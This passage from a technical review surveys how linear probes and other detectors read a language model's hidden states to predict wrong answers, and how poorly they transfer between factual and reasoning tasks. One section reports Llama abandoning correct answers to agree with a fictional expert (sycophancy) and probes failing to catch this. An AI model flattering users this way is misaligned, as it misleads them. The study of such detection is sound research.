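3. Record the hidden state at one token and one layer, using the same position for every answer.
4. Fit one weight to each number in the hidden state, so that the weighted sum is high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, get their labels from a second language model, which compares each answer with a reference answer. They read the hidden state at the stop token, the marker that ends the answer, and fit the weights by logistic regression. This means choosing weights θ and an offset b that minimise:

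(1/N) · Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i(θ·h_i + b))) + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here h_i is the hidden state for answer i, and y_i is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the weighted sum θ·h + b is 2, the loss is log(1 + e^−2), or about 0.13, for a right answer and about 2.13 for a wrong one. The wrong answer therefore changes the weights much more during fitting. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

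The offset b moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect AUROC. The length of θ doesn't affect it either. Only the direction of θ matters, so researchers often speak of a "truth direction" and ask whether different tasks share one.

The labels limit what these probes can detect. On a mathematics problem, the label depends only on the final answer, so the probes learn to detect wrong answers, which usually but not always come from an invalid step.

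### Which token to read

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that it matters a great deal which token a probe reads. They let four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer freely, so the answer could be one word in a long sentence. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only changing "Hartford" would make the answer wrong. They call such words exact answer tokens and find them with simple matching rules or a language model.

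The table compares two positions for the probe. It also includes a score that needs no training, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities.

| Model | TriviaQA: lowest logit | TriviaQA: probe at end of question | TriviaQA: probe at exact answer | Math: lowest logit | Math: probe at end of question | Math: probe at exact answer |
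|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

*AUROC of probes trained and tested on the same dataset, from Orgad and colleagues. Math is a set of short word problems.*

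Moving the probe from the question to the answer raises the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.10 on trivia and by 0.13 to 0.23 on mathematics. A plausible explanation is that the model either has a fact or lacks it by the time the question ends, while whether a calculation succeeds depends on the steps it takes while answering.

These results are good evidence for a shared method, but not for a single set of weights. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on ten datasets, including trivia, word problems, film reviews and sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and tested each probe on the other nine. Most AUROCs were above chance (0.5), but a transferred probe rarely did better than the lowest logit on the same dataset, a score that needs no training.

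Two choices in the experiment even favour transfer. Orgad and colleagues picked the token and layer that work best on the test dataset, and they counted an AUROC of 0.2 as 0.8 because the signal might be reversed. Someone using the probe on a new task would not know to reverse the signal.

Probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA and questions about film casts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truth. They also report an asymmetric transfer from TriviaQA to Math that they can't explain.

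### Different tasks, different directions

In June 2025, Azizian and colleagues looked for a geometric explanation. They used seven datasets:

- NQ (questions that people typed into Google) and SimpleQA, both sets of general factual questions
- TriviaQA and SQuAD, which they describe as reading comprehension on general topics
- BioASQ, a set of biology questions
- SVAMP, which contains simple arithmetic problems, and GSM8K, which contains harder ones

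Researchers trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others, using Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini. Probes trained on TriviaQA, NQ or SimpleQA also worked on the other two. Probes transferred poorly between these datasets and the mathematics ones, and AUROC also fell sharply for most other pairings. The pattern was similar across all three models, two layers and two token positions.

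Probes also transferred poorly between BioASQ and the other datasets, although BioASQ's questions are about facts. So a change of subject can be enough to make a probe fail, even when the kind of error stays the same. This makes it harder to attribute the failure on mathematics specifically to the difference between facts and reasoning.

Azizian and colleagues then compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. TriviaQA and NQ had a similarity above 0.7, but most pairs were below 0.5. Across the 42 pairings of a training set with a different test set, pairs with more similar directions lost less AUROC. The correlation was 0.59, so similarity accounts for about a third of the variation in how well probes transfer (R² = 0.35).

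The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title is a little too strong here. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of Qwen's hidden state, typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. Two probes with a cosine of 0.3 would be much more similar than that.

They also trained sparse probes, which replace the last term of the loss with λ‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the remaining weights show which of the 3,584 numbers a probe uses. The sparse probes were about as accurate as the ordinary ones. Most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of their numbers, though the TriviaQA and NQ probes shared more than 30%.

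Low overlap and low cosine similarity between two probes can't by themselves prove that the tasks use different signals. If two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only one and a probe that uses only the other would have no overlap and a cosine of 0, yet they would rank every answer identically. The poor AUROCs on new tasks are better evidence, because two probes that ranked answers identically would transfer perfectly.

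A two-dimensional map of the hidden states suggests another reason for the failures. The answers cluster by task, and the difference between right and wrong answers is small compared with the distance between clusters. Training a probe on one cluster therefore gives it no information about the direction that separates wrong answers from right ones in another.

### Training on several tasks at once

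An obvious remedy is to train the probe on a mixture of tasks, in the hope that it will learn only what they have in common. Azizian and colleagues tried this, and their results differed greatly depending on whether the mixture included the target task.

On each of seven tasks, a probe trained on the other six did much worse than one trained for that task. A network of 16 small classifiers, with a gate that learns which of them to use for each answer, did no better on an unseen task than a single linear probe trained on the same six datasets. The network still fell short when its settings were chosen using results on the unseen task.

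In another test, they took the six directions learned from the other tasks and searched for the best weighted combination of them, using labelled answers from the target task:

θ_α = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

Even with this help, the combination did worse than a probe trained freely on the target, so the other six probes must not have learned at least part of the useful signal.

A probe trained on all seven tasks, including the target, performed only slightly worse than one trained on the target task alone. Adding up the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well. As a simplified example of how this is possible, suppose wrong factual answers differ from right ones only along one axis, and wrong mathematical answers only along a second, perpendicular axis. A probe trained on either task then fails on the other. But a probe that adds the two axes together responds to both kinds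 of error, as long as factual answers vary little along the second axis and mathematical answers vary little along the first.

So a single probe can rank both factual and mathematical answers nearly as well as separate probes can, if it is trained on examples of both. The "orthogonal" in the title is consistent with this. It means that, at least for these models, a probe trained only on facts will not work on mathematics.

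It is still unclear whether one threshold would suit every task, because Azizian and colleagues checked thresholds only for probes trained without the target task. At the default threshold, the probes accepted an average of 34% of wrong answers as correct, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The researchers then tried to limit this to 30% with conformal prediction, a method that uses extra labelled answers to set a threshold that limits mistakes. The standard version lowered the average to 25%, but the probes still accepted at least 47% of wrong answers in the worst fifth of cases. A stricter version designed for multiple tasks accepted only 9% of wrong answers on average, but it also accepted only 24% of correct answers, compared with 52% at the default threshold.

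### From trivia to sums and word problems

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, give exact figures for the move from facts to mathematics. Their probe reads the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, and predicts whether the coming answer will be right. Instead of logistic regression they use an even simpler recipe, in which the direction is the difference between two averages:

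w = μ_true − μ_false

μ_true is the average hidden state for questions that the model goes on to answer correctly, and μ_false is the average for the rest. They trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on questions about which country a city is in, when a notable person was born and which country won an Olympic event, as well as on simple arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?") and GSM8K.

| Model | TriviaQA | Cities | Birth years | Medals | Simple arithmetic | GSM8K |
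|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

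*AUROC of probes trained on TriviaQA, from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues.*

Probes trained on trivia perform at or slightly above chance on GSM8K. Their GSM8K results stay near chance however many trivia questions they are trained on, while about 2,560 trivia questions are enough to match the full set of 48,540.

The trivia probe fails on word problems, which need several steps, rather than on arithmetic in general. For every model in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' table, it does better on simple arithmetic than on factual questions about Olympic medals. These results count against their description of the split, which is that models may represent "factual correctness" and "arithmetic correctness" separately.

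Poor transfer is not the only cause of the GSM8K result. The models answered only 11% to 44% of these problems correctly, and the researchers did not prompt them to reason. A question-only probe has to predict whether a calculation will succeed before it begins, and even a probe trained on GSM8K reached an accuracy of only 0.65 to 0.67, compared with about 0.50 for the trivia probes. (These accuracies appear to give right and wrong answers equal weight, because otherwise a probe could reach 0.89 on Mistral 7B by predicting failure every time.) So training on the right task helps, but much of the information a detector needs is not yet available when the question ends. Orgad and colleagues' probes, which read the answer itself, did far better on word problems.

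The choice of layer explains less of the failure. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose each model's layer using TriviaQA. When they instead used the best layer for each test set, the trivia probe's score on simple arithmetic rose from 0.835 to 0.979 for Llama 3.3 70B, but the highest score for any model on GSM8K was still only 0.678.

In the same experiment, the trivia probe for Llama 3.3 70B ranks simple arithmetic questions well, with an AUROC of 0.835, but its accuracy is only 0.520 with a threshold chosen on trivia, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on arithmetic, with its own threshold, has an accuracy of 0.943. To use the trivia probe on arithmetic, a developer would first have to collect labelled arithmetic examples and reset the threshold.

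### From one kind of reasoning to another

If facts and reasoning each had their own signal, a probe trained on mathematics should at least work on logic puzzles. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, using models trained to write long chains of reasoning. Such a model often reaches an answer, writes "wait" or "alternatively", and tries again. The researchers split the text at words like these, had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether the answer in each piece was correct, and trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the piece. The probe could be a small neural network, but a linear probe was often enough.

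| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

*AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, from Zhang and colleagues. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.*

Probes trained on GSM8K and MATH, the two larger mathematics sets, each work well on the other set, even though MATH is considerably harder. Transfer to logic is less clear. The GSM8K probe does little better than guessing there, but the MATH probe scores only 0.04 below a probe trained on KnowLogic, which itself scores only 0.67. The logic probe works fairly well on mathematics and even matches a mathematics-trained probe on AIME, although the AIME test set has only 30 problems and 323 intermediate answers.

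Zhang and colleagues conclude that their probes do not transfer reliably between logic and mathematics. The AUROCs alone would support a milder conclusion, but calibration got much worse. They measure calibration by the average gap between a probe's predicted probability that an answer is right and the share of answers that are right. For the logic probe, this gap is 0.07 on logic questions and 0.31 on AIME. The probe ranks AIME answers well but greatly misjudges how likely they are to be right, so a threshold chosen on logic puzzles would not work on AIME.

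The study supports the idea that signs of a reasoning error accumulate as the model writes. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower when it used the hidden state a tenth of the way through the passage leading to an answer than when it used the one at the end. The study has no factual task, so we can't tell from it whether any of these probes would catch a factual error such as a wrong date.

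### The kind of error or the number of steps

Word problems differ from trivia in both subject and number of steps, so the experiments above can't separate the two explanations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, designed tasks that partly separate them. They gave models true and false statements, labelled in advance, and trained linear probes on each layer's hidden state at the final full stop. Their probes therefore measure whether a model represents the truth of a sentence it reads, which is not quite the same as the correctness of an answer it has written.

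The simplest factual statements are claims that a city is in a particular country. Harder ones add a "not", join two such statements, or require counting, as in the claim that exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany. All of them require the same knowledge of where cities are. The arithmetic statements have one, two or three operations, from 37 + 15 = 52 up to (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. The results in the false versions are off by at most 10.

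In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe can separate true from false statements about single cities almost perfectly from layer 4. Whether a statement is true becomes readable only in much later layers when it involves arithmetic or counting over five cities. Poulis and colleagues argue that this is because the model can retrieve a fact directly but has to calculate a sum before it can represent whether the stated result is right.

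Success with facts in the early layers can be misleading, however. Between layers 4 and 10, the single-city probe gets an AUROC of about 0 on statements with "not", meaning it almost always scores false statements above true ones. It has learned a feature of the wording that goes with truth only in sentences without "not". The problem disappears in the middle layers, so it can't explain Azizian and colleagues' results, which come from the last layer and one three quarters of the way up.

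The strongest evidence that steps matter comes from the counting tasks. A probe trained on single cities works on joined statements but fails on counting over five cities. A probe trained on counting over two cities scores only 0.57 on the five-city version, while a probe trained on that version scores 0.82. The facts are all of the same kind, and the 0.82 shows that the five-city version has a signal to find. With two cities, the model may be able to skip the counting and just check whether both are in the country. The score of a probe trained for the task drops as soon as the list has three cities, and changes little with a fourth and fifth. The difficulty therefore seems to come from having to count at all, rather than from each extra step making the task a bit harder.

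A probe trained on one-step sums transfers much better to the simple factual statements, including the joined and negated ones, than to sums with two or three operations. Its mean AUROC on the factual statements is 0.96 at layer 25. A probe trained on sums with two operations scores below 0.65 on sums with three.

Together with the trivia probes' success on simple arithmetic, this makes it unlikely that probes fail just because facts and arithmetic are different subjects. The need to compute and hold intermediate results looks more important. But the number of steps doesn't fully explain the results. Azizian and colleagues' factual probes failed on biology questions, and Zhang and colleagues' mathematics probes transferred between two datasets that both need many steps. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model had written down its intermediate results, so it may not have needed to hold them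 all in one hidden state.

The design also leaves some doubt about whether the number of reasoning steps explains the poor transfer. Harder statements are longer, as Poulis and colleagues point out, and length could affect the probes directly. The signal is also weaker on hard tasks. At layer 25, the probe's direction accounts for 17% of the variation in hidden states for single-city statements, but only about 1% for five-city counting and one-step sums, and 0.5% for three-step sums. Some of what looks like poor transfer may be a faint signal that would be hard for any probe to detect. The 0.96 is also for transfer from arithmetic to facts, while a developer who trains on trivia needs transfer the other way.

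Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty and kept the subject fixed. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) instead compared types of truth at similar difficulty. They propose that models have truth directions ranging from general to narrow.

### Telling the model to judge

In most of these tests, the model only read a statement. Poulis and colleagues also tried putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, which changed the directions the probes learned. For simple facts, the directions with and without the instruction were almost at right angles in some layers, but differently worded instructions led to very similar directions.

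Transfer from arithmetic to simple facts improved from 0.96 to 1.0 for the one-step probe and from weak to 0.96 for the two-step probe. Extra words alone don't explain this, because neither a nonsense sentence ("Green table running bright.") nor a request to read the statement produced the same gain. The final "Answer:" seems necessary, since without it the directions stayed close to those learned with no instruction. This is probably because "Answer:" makes the model prepare a verdict at the token the probe reads.

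A developer could easily use this by asking the model to judge its own answer and running a probe on the last token of the request. The probe would need training with the same kind of request, because probes trained on bare statements often did worse when Poulis and colleagues added the instruction at test time. The gain also depends on the model family. In the two Llama models, it appeared when probes trained on arithmetic were tested on simple facts, but in the two Gemma models, it was larger for probes trained on counting. In all four models, probes transferred poorly to the harder factual tasks whatever the prompt.

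## What factual and reasoning errors share inside the model

A model may represent factual and reasoning errors in a common way even if a probe trained on trivia fails on mathematics. The probe learned whatever separated right from wrong trivia answers, and it wasn't trained to find features that also work on other tasks. Researchers have since looked for a common signal by training on more varied data and by using more of the model's activity than a single hidden state.

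### Training on many datasets

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find a probe that works across datasets, using LLaMA2-7B-chat. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. They then collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, including those eight, and trained a new probe on the other 41. It was about 70% accurate on the same eight.

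Their probe uses the outputs of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. LLaMA2-7B has 1,024 heads. The researchers trained a small probe on each head, picked the heads that did best on each training dataset, and trained the final probe on their combined outputs. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since about ten examples from each dataset were enough for good results.

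The eight test datasets cover sentence completion, short factual questions and summarisation, so none of them tests mathematics or formal logic. Many of the wrong answers came from multiple-choice options or were written by GPT models, so they were not LLaMA's own mistakes. The study provides evidence of a factual signal that extends beyond one dataset, but it doesn't show whether reasoning errors share that signal.

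### Five types of truth

In February 2026, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, included logic. They compared five types of statement:

- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** if a = b and b = c, then a equals c.
- **Fictional:** Peter Pan can fly.
- **Ethical:** a description of an action, followed by a verdict on whether it is wrong.

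Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 600 true statements and 600 false versions for each type except the ethical one. Ying and colleagues presented each statement to Llama-3.3-70B as if it were the model's own reply to a request for a fact. They averaged the layer 33 hidden states over the statement's tokens and trained a linear probe on these averages.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type it was trained on and also worked well on the other four types. A probe trained on definitions, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical facts. The researchers had chosen layer 33 because probes transferred well between these types there, so the results are slightly biased towards transfer.

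The logical items are short statements, such as "99 < 100" or the rule that "if P then Q" has the contrapositive "if not Q, then not P". A large model can probably recognise most of them without deriving anything, and none contains a chain of steps in which one could be invalid. The result agrees with Poulis and colleagues' finding that probes transfer from one-step sums to simple facts, but it doesn't show that a probe trained on facts would find the bad step in a ten-line solution.

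Ying and colleagues also tested the probes on sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They asked Llama multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a message added from a fictional expert who preferred a different answer. Llama switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time. They paired these cases with others in which the expert agreed with Llama's original answer.

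Probes trained on the five types had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on this test. The result was similar when the researchers kept only questions that Llama had originally answered correctly. Every sycophantic answer in that version is also wrong, so the probes were missing ordinary science and mathematics errors, not just a subtle form of dishonesty.

The probes also failed on a second set, in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted true statements in this set as lies because they went against the user's request. A probe trained on this set had an AUROC of 0.28 on the five ordinary types. Reversing its scores would have given 0.72, so the probe had partly learned literal truth, but with the labels swapped. This failure is due as much to the definition of a lie as to the model.

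A single probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each set as the best individual probe, including on both sets where the earlier probes had failed.

Probes failed less badly on sycophancy in base models, which predict text and have not yet been trained as chat assistants. In a version of the test without the ethical statements, probes scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. Further training can therefore change how well a probe transfers, so a developer who updates a model would need to test the detector again.

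### Comparing probes by their scores

Azizian and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two probes only moderately predicts how well they transfer. Ying and colleagues argue that plain cosine similarity is the wrong measure because it treats every dimension of the hidden state as equally important. Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation in Ying and colleagues' data lies along fewer than 100 directions. A probe's weights along the other directions barely affect its scores but can largely determine its cosine similarity to another probe.

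They use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / ( √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weight vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. The matrix records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. If Σ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine.

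Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 0.01. Probe A has weights (1, 10) and probe B has weights (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/101, or about −0.98, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or about +0.98. The Mahalanobis cosine is the useful measure here because the second number hardly varies between answers, so both probes rank answers almost entirely by the first.

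w_Aᵀ Σ w_B is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the whole fraction is the correlation between those scores. It is 1 even when the probes use different numbers, as long as those numbers always rise and fall together.

Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the Mahalanobis cosine's R² was always at least 0.95, while the ordinary cosine's fell as low as 0.01.

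This is less surprising than it looks, because if a probe trained on the target task separates right from wrong almost perfectly, any other probe whose scores closely follow it will too. Computing the measure also requires labelled examples from the target task to train that probe, so a developer can use it to understand a failure but not to predict one on a task without labels. The measure does confirm that low ordinary cosines are weak evidence for separate signals.

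### Removing directions from the hidden states

Ying and colleagues propose that general and narrow truth directions exist side by side, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement learns a mixture of them. To test this, they removed directions from the hidden states one at a time. If v is a direction of length 1, the operation is:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Researchers trained a probe on all the datasets together, removed its direction so that no later probe could use information along it, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions all worked well across the datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a dataset about concealed insider trading.

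They then removed these general directions, and those shared by only some of the datasets, and trained probes on each dataset separately. Most of the new probes were still accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the rest. This is good evidence that models hold narrow signals as well as broad ones, and explains how a probe can be excellent on one task and useless on another.

In a further test, the researchers erased everything that a linear probe could use to judge one type of statement. Probes for the other types remained accurate on their own data, but some no longer transferred to particular types while still transferring to others. An optimisation that fitted all these results assigned most of the shared signal to groups of three to six datasets. By this account, the model has many overlapping truth directions, rather than a single one or a separate one for each subject.

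The general direction may not play any part in how the model produces answers. Ying and colleagues added narrow and general directions to the activity of Llama-3.1-8B and measured its preference for right over wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. On average, the narrow directions increased the preference for the right answer by 0.05 in log-probability, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the researchers suggest that the general direction may just be a sum of narrow ones that a probe can find but the model does not use. A detector could still use such a sum, but there would be less reason to expect it to work on a new kind of error.

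### From invented names to mathematics

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues tested transfer from facts to multi-step reasoning more directly in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (September 2025). They trained detectors to find invented names, dates, quantities and citations in long answers, then tried them on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

To get the labels, they had language models write detailed answers to thousands of factual prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, picked out each name, date or similar item and checked it. The researchers then trained a probe that gives a score to every token:

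p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

Here h_i is the hidden state at token i, from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A name or date gets the highest score among its tokens. Part of the training loss uses the same maximum, because often only a few tokens in a phrase are wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the last two digits.

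They also trained a stronger version with LoRA, a method that adds a small number of trainable weights to the model itself. They trained both versions on about 25,000 answers in total, including some short ones to TriviaQA questions.

Mathematical solutions have no names or dates to check, so Obeso and colleagues gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token. They tested 500 problems and used a language model to check whether each final answer was right.

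| Method | LongFact, 8B | LongFact, 70B | TriviaQA, 8B | TriviaQA, 70B | MATH, 8B | MATH, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.706 | 0.902 | 0.812 | 0.714 | 0.780 |
| Token entropy | 0.742 | 0.712 | 0.938 | 0.842 | 0.782 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.714 | 0.910 | 0.810 | 0.852 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.918 | 0.948 | 0.845 | 0.864 |
| LoRA probe | 0.894 | 0.905 | 0.965 | 0.983 | 0.885 | 0.875 |

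*AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, from Obeso and colleagues. LongFact is a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers.*

An AUROC of 0.845 to 0.885 on MATH is well above the near-chance results that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got when they tested probes trained on trivia on word problems. Their probes read only the question, while the probes tested on MATH read every token of the solution.

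Scoring by the maximum could give longer solutions higher scores, because they have more chances to contain a high-scoring token, and wrong solutions may tend to be longer. But perplexity and token entropy also used the maximum and scored only 0.69 to 0.78, so length is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Semantic entropy slightly beats the linear probe on MATH for the smaller model. Obeso and colleagues clustered only the final answers, so differences in wording didn't affect the score. But semantic entropy requires generating ten extra solutions for every problem, while the linear probe adds almost no computation beyond generating the original solution.

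The change from facts to mathematics may also be smaller than it seems. The annotators' instructions cover specific quantities and statistics, so the probes were trained on many invented numbers. A signal that a number is unreliable would help detect both a made-up population figure and a wrong sum. That would count as a shared signal, but it might not help detect an invalid proof step with no suspicious number in it.

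Obeso and colleagues state that their method does not explicitly target reasoning errors and that the extent of this generalisation needs more study. Since the MATH labels depend on the final answer, the test doesn't show whether the highest-scoring token is near the mistake. The table also doesn't cover thresholds. With a threshold set on MATH itself to flag 10% of the correct solutions, the linear probes caught 57% of the smaller model's wrong solutions and 69% of the larger model's. It is unclear how many wrong solutions a threshold chosen on names and dates would catch.

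Another of their experiments suggests that the form of the training text matters. Probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of trivia-trained probes on TriviaQA, but probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 below the long-answer probes on long answers, however many examples they had. Many of the probes that failed on mathematics in earlier studies had been trained on short answers, which may partly explain why they failed. Nobody has tested this directly by training the same kind of probe separately on short and long factual answers and comparing the two on mathematics.

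### From reasoning benchmarks to facts

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026) tests transfer the other way, by training a detector on one reasoning benchmark at a time and then checking whether it recognises factual errors. The detector combines three kinds of information about the residual stream, which is the sequence of hidden states that a token passes through from layer to layer.

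The first is motion, the change from one layer to the next:

d_t,ℓ = h_t,ℓ+1 − h_t,ℓ

Here h_t,ℓ is the hidden state of token t at layer ℓ. Subtraction cancels anything that stays the same between layers, which often includes information about the wording. If a state goes from (5, 1) to (5, 3), the motion is (0, 2) because the unchanged 5 cancels out. This should make it harder for the detector to learn the vocabulary of its training set. A recurrent network takes the motion over all tokens and layers as input.

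But subtraction can also remove useful information about where the states are. A state that goes from (−5, 1) to (−5, 3) has the same motion as one that goes from (5, 1) to (5, 3), even if 5 and −5 correspond to quite different situations. The other two parts therefore restore some of this information. Both divide each state by its length, u = h/‖h‖, and use six of the model's middle and later layers.

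The detector represents the region by compressing the states of the answer's last token and replacing the result with the nearest of 128 learned reference points. This part of the detector treats all answers assigned to the same point identically. The detector represents the direction of the states in finer detail, using both the last token and an average over the answer. A small network combines the three into one score.

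The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a question with each candidate answer in turn and counted how often the correct candidate got the highest score. On reasoning benchmarks outside the training set, the detector averaged 67% to 75%, depending on the training benchmark. A linear probe averaged 46% to 64%, and motion alone averaged 58% to 67%.

They then tested it on four factual datasets. In the three FACTOR datasets, each wrong option changes a single fact in a correct passage. In VitaminC, the task is to judge whether evidence supports a claim. The table also includes the model's own likelihood, a method that needs no training and picks the answer whose tokens have the highest average log-probability.

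| Factual set | Linear probe | Motion only | All three parts | Model's own likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR-wiki | 30.0 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.9 |
| FACTOR-news | 31.2 | 44.9 | 58.2 | 72.3 |
| FACTOR-expert | 55.5 | 50.8 | 69.5 | 74.6 |
| VitaminC | 62.3 | 57.6 | 67.1 | 65.1 |

*Percentage of questions for which each method chose the correct candidate, from *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*. The trained detectors' results are averages over three reasoning benchmarks used for training.*

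The full detector beats both trained alternatives on every set, but the model's own likelihood beats it on all three FACTOR sets. The researchers explain that changing one fact in a fluent passage usually makes the passage less likely, so likelihood closely tracks truth on these sets. On the reasoning benchmarks, likelihood averages only 55%, compared with 73% for the detector. The detector therefore transfers to facts, but on most of these factual tests a developer would do better with likelihood, which needs no training.

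On VitaminC the detector leads by only two points, and it falls behind when trained on one of the three training benchmarks. The paper gives chance on this set as 25%, but it also reports that 54.4% of a sample of VitaminC candidates are incorrect. That implies about two candidates per question and a chance level of at least 46%, which would make the 67.1% result much weaker than it appears.

Calling the detector "trained on reasoning" also overstates how much reasoning its training data requires. The six training benchmarks include school science questions, questions about everyday objects, and descriptions of events to complete. Many of the science questions require facts as much as inference, and none of the benchmarks requires the model to write out and check a derivation. A detector trained on them has already had to separate true facts from false ones, so its success on FACTOR and VitaminC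 doesn't show that invalid steps and false facts share a signal.

The researchers also cite, as evidence for a shared signal, that factual answers use only reference points that reasoning answers also use. But the detector learned those points from a reasoning benchmark and had to assign every factual answer to one of them, so a large overlap was likely anyway. The reference point alone is also little help in predicting some factual errors. On FACTOR-expert, it predicts whether a candidate is correct with 76.1% accuracy, while calling every candidate wrong would give 75.0%.

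Scoring the three parts separately suggests that the most useful part varies by task. With training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, direction was the best single part on that benchmark and on FACTOR-expert, while motion was the best on VitaminC. On FACTOR-expert, direction alone was correct 69.5% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the combination.

This detector's biggest practical limit is that it only chooses among given answers. The candidates for one question share its topic and difficulty, so differences between questions cannot affect the choice. In ordinary use, a detector must classify a single answer as right or wrong, which the paper does not test. This is much harder because hidden states differ far more between tasks than between right and wrong answers, as Azizian and colleagues found.

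### Leaving one benchmark out

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) scores single answers and includes a test on GSM8K. The detector treats parts of the hidden states as points in a network, each belonging to one layer, one token and one block of numbers. The connections between points encode their distance and the similarity of their contents. An attention network learns which connections matter and combines everything into one probability.

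For each of eight models, the researchers trained CHORD on six benchmarks and tested it on a seventh. Its mean AUROC was 0.780, compared with 0.715 for InterrogateLLM, the best method that needs no training, and between 0.637 and 0.680 for four ordinary trained detectors. When GSM8K was the test benchmark, CHORD scored 0.801 on Qwen3-14B and 0.819 on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, while the four ordinary detectors scored between 0.665 and 0.708 on these models.

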